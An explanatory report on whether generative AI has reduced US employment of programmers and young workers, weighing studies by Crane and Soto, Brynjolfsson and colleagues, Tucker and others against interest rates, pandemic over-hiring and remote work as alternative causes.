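Relative to this benchmark, coder employment has grown about 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it, so industry conditions explain only a small part of the raw 3.9-point slowdown. The least AI-exposed fifth of jobs showed no clear change in the main version of the same test. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* describes adjusted coder employment as falling by about three points a year, but the actual number of coders was still growing.

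The direction of the result is more secure than its size. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 2.0 to 4.5 points. When Crane and Soto included coders in each industry's growth rate, the estimate fell to 2.2 points, partly because any loss of coders then lowers the benchmark too. It also depends on who counts as a coder:

| Group | Slowdown, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Main definition | 3.2 |
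| A quarter smaller | 2.8 |
| Half the size | 1.2 |
| A quarter larger | 1.9 |
| Twice the size | 1.8 |
| Without software developers | 4.2 |

A larger group should show a smaller effect because it includes people who program less. But the smaller groups, which contain the jobs where programming matters most, slowed less than the main group. The half-size group consists mostly of developers and programmers, judging by Crane and Soto's ranking of occupations, and the slowdown was larger when they removed developers. This suggests that employment has held up better for developers than for other coders, which counts against the idea that AI coding tools are behind the slowdown, since developers are among the heaviest users of those tools. Crane and Soto take a more favorable view because they chose their group to be large enough to measure and focused enough to show an effect, and so did not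 expect the result to hold for every definition.

The timing is also uncertain. The gap between coders and their benchmark did not clearly widen until mid-2024, which is consistent with employers needing time to react. But a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test treated the end of the pandemic and a later change as a single change.

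### The missing 500,000 jobs

The study is also the source of a widely repeated figure of 500,000 missing coder jobs. Crane and Soto started with 5.735 million coders in November 2022 and applied a 3% annual shortfall, compounded over three years. That leaves 5.23 million, about 500,000 fewer. The range of 2.0 to 4.5 points would give about 330,000 to 740,000, and the lower estimate of 2.2 points would give about 370,000.

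Crane and Soto say this does not mean AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs. At a growth rate of 1% a year, the country would have gained about 170,000 coders over those three years, so the shortfall is mostly growth that did not happen. Many people who would have become coders probably found other work, some of it well paid. AI may also be moving programming into other occupations. For example, a manager who now builds the department's software with an AI tool still counts as a manager. The calculation leaves out any jobs AI creates by making the economy more productive.

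Crane and Soto's totals come from the employer survey, which mostly leaves out freelancers, but they don't say whether they also removed self-employed people from the household data. If they did, a shift towards freelancing would look like a loss of jobs. If they didn't, a coder who leaves a company to freelance still counts as a coder in their figures, and the shortfall covers freelance work as well as payroll jobs.

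Pay has held up better than employment growth. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages around 2022. In the information sector, average hourly pay rose 5.2% in the year to August 2026, compared with 3.1% across the economy. According to Human Resources Director, this suggests that companies are keeping fewer but more senior people. Average pay can rise when low-paid staff leave or companies stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. Average pay is therefore a poor measure of demand for workers if job losses are concentrated among the young.

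### Job postings fell much further than jobs

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of its postings, set at 100 for February 1, 2020. US software postings peaked on February 28, 2022, at about 2.3 times that level, according to Pallás. They had already dropped 39% by the day ChatGPT came out, just over half of the total fall, so AI chatbots can't have caused that part of the decline.

Software postings have since partly recovered, rising 28% between May 2025 and October 9, 2026, while postings for all jobs were flat. Indeed reported in July 2026 that software postings had grown almost 15% since the launch of Claude Code, while all postings had fallen 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

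Other counts also show a recovery. CompTIA counted nearly 380,000 active tech postings in December 2025, usually a slow month for hiring, and about 603,000 in July 2026. By September, employer demand for tech workers was at its highest in three years (CompTIA, 2026). Only about 14,000 of the July postings listed AI or machine learning skills, CBINEWS reports, compared with about 46,000 for software developers.

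The recovery in postings is good evidence against the claim that coding agents have ended demand for developers, because it happened while those agents were spreading. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, since postings might have recovered further without AI. The index also doesn't show whether employers want beginners or experienced developers.

Postings can fall much further than employment because they track new hiring. Suppose a company with 100 developers normally hires 15 a year, ten to replace people who leave and five to grow. To shrink by five instead, it would hire only five, so its postings would fall by two-thirds and its workforce by 5%. Similarly, software postings fell around 70% from their peak, while employment in computer systems design fell about 5%. Pallás concludes that companies cut back on hiring much more than they fired people, which is probably right,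 although the two figures cover different groups of workers.

A posting is also an unreliable sign of a real vacancy. A company may hire several engineers through one advertisement, or advertise a job it does not intend to fill. According to Pallás, the recruiting software company Greenhouse estimated that 18% to 22% of postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs". The trend in postings is still informative if that share stays constant, but if it varies from year to year, part of the fall or recovery may not reflect a change in real vacancies.

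### Has AI created a million jobs?

In September 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated that AI had created around one million jobs in the United States. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) repeated the figure, but it comes from The Economist's own calculation.

The Economist's estimate of 1.05 million additional jobs has two parts. For the first, it picked five industries involved in building data centers, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, and found that since 2023 they had added about 320,000 more jobs than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. The second covers professions close to AI, namely engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists. Since 2022, these had added about 730,000 more jobs than they would have if they had grown only as fast as professional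 employment overall.

The Economist acknowledges that AI did not create all of these jobs, because upgrades to the power grid and other factory building also needed workers. A more serious weakness is that the larger part of the estimate may attribute an older trend to AI. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already growing more than three percentage points a year faster than total private employment. If employment of software developers is still growing faster than that of other professionals, some of the difference probably continues that trend.

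This also explains how developers can add to a surplus in The Economist's estimate but be part of a 500,000 shortfall in Crane and Soto's. The Economist compares them with other professionals since 2022. Crane and Soto compare coders with their colleagues in the same industries, and with how coders were doing before ChatGPT. An occupation that slows from very fast to moderate growth can still outgrow other professions while falling short of its own earlier trend. Crane and Soto's approach is better suited to finding what changed when AI arrived, because it accounts for that trend.

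The Economist cites two other estimates that count AI jobs more directly. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, searched career histories for positions at AI companies and for AI-specific roles elsewhere. His preliminary result is that about 1% of professional jobs, or roughly a million, would not exist without AI, with the share rising to 4% to 5% in computer occupations and life sciences. LinkedIn estimates that employers created about 640,000 AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025, along with nearly half a million in data centers. The two estimates are not independent, because Levanon's data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles. They may also include some people whose work hardly changed when their title went from data scientist to AI engineer.

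Very few of the new jobs are at the companies that build the leading AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together probably employed fewer than 15,000 people when Crane and Soto wrote their paper in early 2026. Even six times that number, to allow for startups and AI teams at other large companies, would be less than 2% of US coders.

These estimates count only jobs gained, so they don't show whether AI has raised or lowered employment overall. The Economist compares its estimate of a million jobs with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI since mid-2023, but that total leaves out hiring that AI prevented. Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* subtracts losses from gains and estimates that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The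 monthly reductions add up to about 190,000 jobs a year, in an economy with 159 million. Both estimates could be roughly right if AI has created a million jobs since 2022 and has eliminated or prevented somewhat more.

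## Are fewer young people working as developers?

In a large sample of US companies, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth since ChatGPT came out, while the number of older developers has grown. The same companies employ fewer young people in other jobs exposed to AI, mostly because they are hiring fewer of them. Studies of government records and online résumés show similar declines among young or junior workers, but they count many occupations together.

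### Who is in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employees up to June 2026 at companies that use ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. The three Stanford researchers first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. The title compares young workers to the canaries that miners once carried to warn them of gas.

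Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only companies with ADP payroll records for every month since January 2021. Otherwise, when a large employer switched to ADP, its existing staff would have looked like thousands of new hires. The researchers also excluded part-time workers, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month.

ADP's researchers assign each of more than 7,000 job titles to an official occupation, but about 30% of the records have no title. Where possible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in missing titles with the same person's title from an earlier or later month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 with these titles included, and 8% without them.

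To measure exposure to AI, they ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings and divided them into five groups. Office jobs tend to rank high, so some groups have far more workers than others. In a similar ADP sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38.3% of the workers and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

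Total employment at the companies in the study grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 2%, while employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40.

### How an 11% fall becomes a 19% gap

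The study's best-known result is that young workers in exposed jobs are 19% behind their peers. It compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations with people of the same age in the other three. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the exposed jobs and grew about 10% in the others. The gap is the shortfall from where exposed employment would be if it had also grown by 10%:

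gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 1 − 0.81 = 19%

For every 1,000 young people who had exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If the number had grown by 10%, as it did in the comparison jobs, there would have been 1,100. The fall in exposed jobs accounts for 110 of the 210 difference, and growth in the comparison jobs, which include nursing assistants, electricians and warehouse workers, accounts for the other 100.

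Youth employment as a whole has fallen by only about 2% because growth in other jobs nearly offset the losses in exposed ones. Exposed jobs accounted for about 57% of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022. Employment in those jobs fell by 11%, while employment in the rest grew by 10%.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, according to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Earlier versions of the study reported 13% for July 2025 and 16% for September 2025, but they used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole company. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

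Older workers show no comparable gap. The next table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It covers a smaller set of companies with records going back to January 2018.

| Age | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 percentage points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

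Only the difference for the youngest group is statistically clear. Any explanation has to account for why employment in exposed jobs has weakened for 24-year-olds but not for 45-year-olds.

### What has happened to developers

The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, not just developers. Customer service representatives, accountants and human resources specialists are among the largest occupations in the most exposed group, and the next group includes lawyers and graphic designers. Removing every computer occupation from the data barely changes the difference between the most and least exposed young workers.

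Employment has fallen further among young developers than among young workers in AI-exposed jobs as a whole. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall in the number of young developers at 20%. The equivalent figure for all young workers in exposed jobs is 11%. The 19% gap is a different measure, although it happens to be close to the 20% fall.

In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study's main charts every month, still showed a large decline in employment among developers aged 22 to 25. Employment had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. The pattern was much the same for customer service representatives. Among home health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, employment had grown most in the youngest group.

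The total number of developers can grow even when the number of young developers falls this much. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of workers in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If their share among developers was similar, losing a fifth of them would cut the total by only about 1.5%, and modest growth among older developers would more than offset that.

The recovery in software job postings has not helped beginners much. Tech Times UK reports that senior and AI-related roles are leading it. An unemployed graduate may therefore see more developer jobs advertised than a year ago but qualify for few of them.

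The recent drop in computer science enrollment can explain little of the decline so far, because most students who chose another major would not have graduated yet.

### Recent months and older age groups

Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across all highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. It was the 34th month in a row with a year-over-year decline. Richardson put June's decline at 4.3%, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts the average since ChatGPT's release at 3.8% a year. July's decline was smaller than both, but one month is too little to show that the decline is easing.

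Youth employment in the least exposed jobs was flat over the year in both months. Its growth accounted for a large part of the gap up to mid-2026, but that growth has at least paused. If the gap keeps widening while youth employment in these jobs stays flat, the cause will be further losses in exposed jobs.

The decline has also begun to reach people in their late twenties. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 2.1% lower in July than a year earlier. This may partly reflect the earlier hiring slowdown, as the people it affected get older. Someone who wasn't hired for such a job at 24 in 2023 is missing from the count of 27-year-olds in 2026, unless they have found one since.

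In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.5% for men. Young men in these occupations are more likely than young women to work in technical jobs such as software development, so the decline is not confined to software. Women's employment has also grown more slowly than men's in the least exposed jobs, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the occupations women work in.

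### Companies are hiring fewer young people

A company can lose its young workers without dismissing anyone, because they get older. If it stopped hiring, it would have no employees aged 22 to 25 after four years, even if nobody left. It has to hire constantly to keep their number steady, so this age group shrinks quickly when hiring slows.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring by dividing the number of people who joined over a year by the number employed at the start, and measured departures the same way. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If companies had been laying off large numbers of young people in exposed jobs, the departure rate there should have risen. Hiring rates, however, fell further in the exposed jobs.

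Layoffs may still play a role in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. This is consistent with the ADP result, because layoffs can rise for some workers while total departures fall, if resignations drop enough.

### Pay has changed much less than employment

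Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that companies were offering young workers less money in exposed jobs, as they might if they wanted fewer of them. Changes in base pay since ChatGPT's release differed little between more and less exposed occupations, or between age groups. When they looked at new hires separately, starting pay for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure.

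Employers may be adjusting pay in ways the study doesn't measure. It excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs. A software company could halve its share awards to new graduates without changing their base salary.

After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for young developers than for older ones, but the gap has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest the faster growth may be because companies hired fewer lower-paid engineers. Another possibility is that fewer suitable young people were available, which would raise pay and reduce hiring. In that case, lower demand for young developers would not be the whole explanation.

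### Losses are larger where people use AI to automate tasks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to separate handing work over to AI from using it to help do the work oneself, because an exposure score does not distinguish between them. Asking Claude to reformat a document and accepting the result counts as automating the task, while working through several drafts of a marketing plan with Claude, or asking it to explain a concept, counts as using it as a complement.

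The researchers compared occupations on three measures at once: how much people used Claude overall, how much of that use was automating, and how much was complementary. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. It was about 4 points lower for ages 26 to 30, and the difference was close to zero for people over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster where such use was more common. Later Claude data gave similar results.

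This is some of the study's most interesting evidence, but the categories are rough. Claude itself sorted the conversations. When a programmer repeatedly gives Claude an error message and asks for a fix, the conversation counts as automating, even though the programmer may be closely involved. The occupations with the most complementary use include registered nurses and general repair workers, whose employment may be growing for reasons largely unrelated to AI. The results are similar after excluding occupations with little Claude use, so those occupations aren't distorting them, but the other problems remain.

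Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners are more vulnerable because they rely on formal knowledge from courses and textbooks, which AI models also learn in training. Experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why an old system fails when two departments use it at once. Youth employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, which fits this idea. But those occupations also employ many college graduates, and the relationship is no longer clear after accounting for education.

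### How well ADP's clients represent the country

Compared with US employers as a whole, the ADP clients in the study include a larger share of manufacturers and large companies, very few employers with fewer than ten workers, and a higher share of jobs exposed to AI. Employment at these companies grew 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the official rate of 3.1%, possibly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only companies that survived the whole period.

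The monthly household survey is too small to check the decline in the ADP data for young developers. It includes only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. Its estimates for young people in a single occupation often move by 20% or more from one month to the next, which is as large as the entire ADP decline.

The Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey is much larger but so far runs only to 2024. The next table uses it to compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. A negative number means growth was lower in the most exposed fifth.

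| Industries | ADP, 2022 to 2024 | Census survey, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The national difference in the Census survey is small and may be zero, which is the strongest reason not to apply the 19% gap to the whole country. The two sources differ most on education, health and public administration, where recent changes to the Census Bureau's population weights explain part of the discrepancy.

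In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources give very similar estimates. About half of US developers work in computer systems design, software publishing, or finance and insurance, which are all part of this group. The Census estimate for the group is imprecise, with a range of roughly −7 to −35 points, and it covers many jobs other than developer jobs. Even so, the decline in exposed entry-level jobs looks better supported in these industries than in the economy as a whole.

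Young developers could also have moved to startups, which a sample of ADP's long-standing clients doesn't represent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let companies enter and leave the sample, but that sample still contains few very small employers. They also cite evidence that startups built around AI tend to have smaller and more senior teams, which makes it less likely that startups have hired most of the missing young developers.

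Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI fell about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The decline was also larger in states where people use Claude most, at about 19%. AI may have caused this pattern, but states with heavy AI use may have other things in common, such as many tech companies that hired too fast during the pandemic.

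### Government records show a similar fall

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, provides an independent check using Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers, grouped by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment. It held steady in less exposed industries.

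As in the ADP data, lower hiring was the main cause. The number of young people hired in the most exposed groups dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared and stayed low. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover without the number of hires recovering, because it is measured against a smaller workforce. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 20 a year, its hiring rate is 20%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 17.6 a year, the rate is still 20%, but it is hiring 12% fewer people.

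Tucker's data classify workers by their employer's industry, not by occupation. The study therefore can't show how much employment fell among young developers, but it shows that the decline in youth employment isn't limited to ADP's clients. It also found that some trends began to change around the start of the pandemic, so some of the 12% may predate ChatGPT's release.

### Online résumés show fewer junior workers at companies that adopt AI

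*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) studies the decline by comparing companies that have adopted AI with those that have not, using LinkedIn résumés and almost 200 million job postings. The data, which Hosseini and Lichtinger updated in May 2026, cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US companies from 2015 to 2025.

The study counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. The researchers searched job postings for AI terms, then used a language model to check whether each job involved that work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had met the test, making up less than 4% of the companies studied but employing about 16% of the workers.

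From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at companies that adopted AI as at other companies. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to the other companies, after six quarters. Senior employment did not show this change. The decline among junior workers was larger in occupations with high exposure to AI, by about 7% between late 2022 and early 2025.

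Most of the decline again came from reduced hiring. Compared with those at other companies, junior workers at adopters became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to get promoted. Adopters also advertised fewer junior jobs, which suggests that they wanted fewer junior workers rather than being unable to find them. The junior jobs they did advertise were less likely to include tasks that AI can do.

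The test for adoption misses companies that have no dedicated AI specialist but whose employees use AI. Some of the comparison companies are therefore using AI too, so the measured difference is probably too small. The 9% is also a difference between companies, so it can't be scaled up to the whole economy. If a graduate takes a job at a company without AI specialists because an adopter isn't hiring, the gap between the two companies widens without anyone losing a job.

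| Study | Young or junior workers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | People of the same age in other occupations | 19% gap after 43 months |
| Tucker | Aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries | Less exposed industries, where employment held steady | 12% fall after 30 months |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | In junior positions, at any age | Junior workers at companies that have not adopted AI | 9% gap after 18 months |

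The studies that covered longer periods found larger declines, as one would expect if companies kept hiring too few young people to replace those who moved up. The three studies also define young workers and exposure to AI differently, so their results don't show a single trend. Their agreement about hiring is more convincing than any single percentage because each study used different records.

Hiring fell surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. The researchers can't test this directly, but if they are right, the decline would be partly reversible, because companies that expected too much of AI in 2023 might have to start hiring beginners again.

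### Graduates without a first job, and evidence from abroad

Payroll records don't show whether a young shop assistant has a computer science degree. Like unemployment rates by occupation, they also miss graduates who are still looking for a first job. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports job growth in occupations that young college graduates typically enter. Even with that growth, more graduates could be ending up in work that doesn't require a degree, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks separately.

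Sorting graduates by what they studied would help track those who don't become developers. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates used to get. A computer science graduate then belongs to an exposed group whether they become a developer, a teacher or a bartender. Sorting by current occupation would move the bartender out of that group and count them as growth in the comparison jobs.

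Evidence from other countries suggests that the problem extends beyond the United States. Hosseini and Lichtinger list a British study by Klein Teeselink and colleagues among those that link AI to falling junior employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Danish data show a similar pattern by age, but that the pattern is no stronger at companies that encourage employees to use AI. The Danish result is a reason for caution about the American figures too, because it shows that young workers in jobs exposed to AI can fall behind even where their own employer's use of AI doesn't seem to be responsible.

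## Is AI the cause, or interest rates and over-hiring?

Rising interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom hurt jobs exposed to AI in 2022, before AI could do much of the work. They probably explain a good part of the early decline in employment among young workers. They explain less well why the gap between exposed and other jobs has kept widening since 2024.

### Hiring fell before ChatGPT

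In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet examined more than 238 million US job postings. Postings in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. OpenAI didn't let companies build its model into their own software until March 2023, and released a version with security guarantees for large businesses that August. Yet almost half of the early decline among young developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023.

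Google sells AI and has an interest in reassuring people, but other data point to a similar date. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely workers in each occupation group were to claim unemployment benefits. The risk in AI-exposed groups began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Millions of LinkedIn profiles also show that, before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

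The risk rose for programmers, who already had GitHub Copilot, but Frank and colleagues point out that it also rose for office staff and architects, who had no such tool. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment as evidence against Hosseini and Lichtinger's suggestion that employers cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

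The decline may have started for one reason and continued for another. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company. If a company cuts its young programmers and its young warehouse staff by 10% each, the comparison shows no gap, because the cuts are attributed to a company-wide problem. A gap appears if the company cuts programmers by 10% but warehouse staff by only 2%. By this measure, the decline in exposed jobs becomes clear only in 2024 and keeps growing after that. The Stanford team accepts that other factors at least partly caused the earlier losses.

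AI is a more plausible cause if the decline began in 2024, as SIEPR notes, because the models were better by then and more companies used them. But the within-company estimates are fragile. They changed more than the simple comparisons did when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing for the August 2026 revision. They still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which company sizes the sample includes. They could also understate AI's effect, because a company that stops all junior hiring because of AI would look like one with general business problems.

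The decline appears even later in the household survey. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found almost no relative decline among young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, then a shortfall of about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. The survey is so noisy that it would probably have missed an earlier shortfall of less than about 11%. When Meng and Chen gave each occupation in each state equal weight, the recent shortfall shrank to 2% and could be zero.

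### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and future profits less valuable, which hurts companies that pay developers now for products that will earn money years later. If rates were the cause, hiring should have fallen from early 2022 and recovered some time after rates came down. The fall should have been largest in industries that depend on cheap capital.

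The first prediction fits the evidence well. Iscenko and Curto Millet also show that about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for exposed jobs fell more than postings for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

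Frank and colleagues tested the idea by letting the link between AI exposure and unemployment risk vary with the Fed's rate. The extra risk after ChatGPT's release had looked large, but it disappeared once they included the rate. This seriously challenges any study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effect. It doesn't prove that rates were responsible, because the whole country has one Fed rate and it rose in the same months as AI spread, so their effects are hard to separate. Benefit claims, like unemployment rates by occupation, also miss graduates who have never had a job.

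The Stanford team instead measured how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past interest rate changes. Jobs exposed to AI were less sensitive than average, while construction, which has little exposure, was very sensitive. When the team compared occupations with similar sensitivity, the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds was almost unchanged. The table shows this result and the team's other checks, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

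| What the comparison holds constant | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed, ages 22–25 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

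The sensitivity measure is a weak point. It comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make physical goods, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. A software startup that lost its funding in 2022 may have behaved very differently from the companies behind those estimates.

Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* separately estimates from Census Bureau records that unexpected changes in monetary policy up to 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025. These changes do not seem to explain the sudden drop in hires after ChatGPT's release, and on average, industries highly exposed to AI were not unusually sensitive to them.

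The gap also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence against rates as the cause than it seems, because they can affect hiring with a delay. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues in *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* that rates are probably still high enough to hold the economy back.

### A hiring freeze hits the youngest first

Even a hiring freeze that treats everyone alike can look like discrimination against beginners, because the youngest age group shrinks quickly when hiring slows. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves early, the 22–25 group shrinks by 25%, while the other age groups stay the same size. The 26–30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains people turning 26.

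Companies across the US economy have been hiring and dismissing few people. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management blames this for young people's difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute also names low hiring as a major cause in *A depressed hires rate is a major cause of labor market weakness*. Low hiring could affect AI-exposed jobs more because many of them require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later.

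Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good answer to that last point. They found a similar gap in occupations that don't usually require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the figures for that age group are more volatile.

A general freeze would have reduced both entry-level and senior hiring, so it is also hard to explain hiring patterns abroad that way. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online résumés to track 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Depending on the country, entry-level hires in recent years were 14% to 29% below their pre-pandemic average, while senior hires were 5% to 21% above theirs.

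Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in AI-exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that junior postings stabilized sooner. Lambert and Schindler, using postings from the same data company, found that ads in exposed occupations increasingly asked for more than three years' experience. The findings may differ because the two papers define a junior job differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet used a classification based on job titles and descriptions, which could miss an employer that keeps the title "software engineer" but now wants five years' experience instead of two.

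### Pandemic over-hiring

Demand for online services jumped during the pandemic, and tech companies hired as if it would last. When growth slowed, they had more staff than they needed and could shrink by not replacing people who left. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, job losses should be worst at tech companies and should end once employment returns to its earlier trend.

In the Stanford data, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the hiring boom, returning the two groups to roughly their pre-pandemic positions by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment in the most exposed jobs below its pre-pandemic level, which a simple correction after the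 boom doesn't explain.

This evidence is less conclusive for software than for exposed jobs in general. Exposed jobs peaked relative to the comparison jobs in mid-2020, when lockdowns had closed restaurants and shops, so part of the peak probably reflects losses in the comparison jobs. Software hiring boomed later, with postings at their highest in early 2022. Software companies may therefore still have had most of their surplus staff when ChatGPT appeared.

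Removing computer occupations barely changes the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead removed all companies in the information sector and computer systems design, the gap shrank only slightly. Over-hiring in tech therefore can't explain why young accountants and customer service workers have fallen behind. But a test that leaves out developers can't explain why there are fewer young developers. In its February note, the Stanford team attributes the steep decline in young developers to "various factors", and over-hiring is surely one of them.

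### Remote work

Remote work can make beginners a worse investment because they need supervision and learn partly by sitting near experienced people. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code, with the largest benefits for younger and newer staff. In their model, a company values a junior employee both for the work they do now and for the senior employee they may become.

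Suppose a junior developer does work worth $90,000 a year, costs $60,000 to employ and takes up $20,000 of a senior colleague's time. The company gains $10,000 a year. After two years the developer is fully trained and the gain rises to $20,000 a year, for a total of $60,000 over four years. If remote work raises the cost of supervision to $25,000 a year and stretches training to three years, the four-year gain falls to $35,000. Hiring someone already trained would gain the company $80,000 in either case, so remote work gives it more reason to hire experienced developers.

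The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Software developers are near the top of both rankings. In a study that looks only at AI exposure, an effect of remote work could easily look like an effect of AI.

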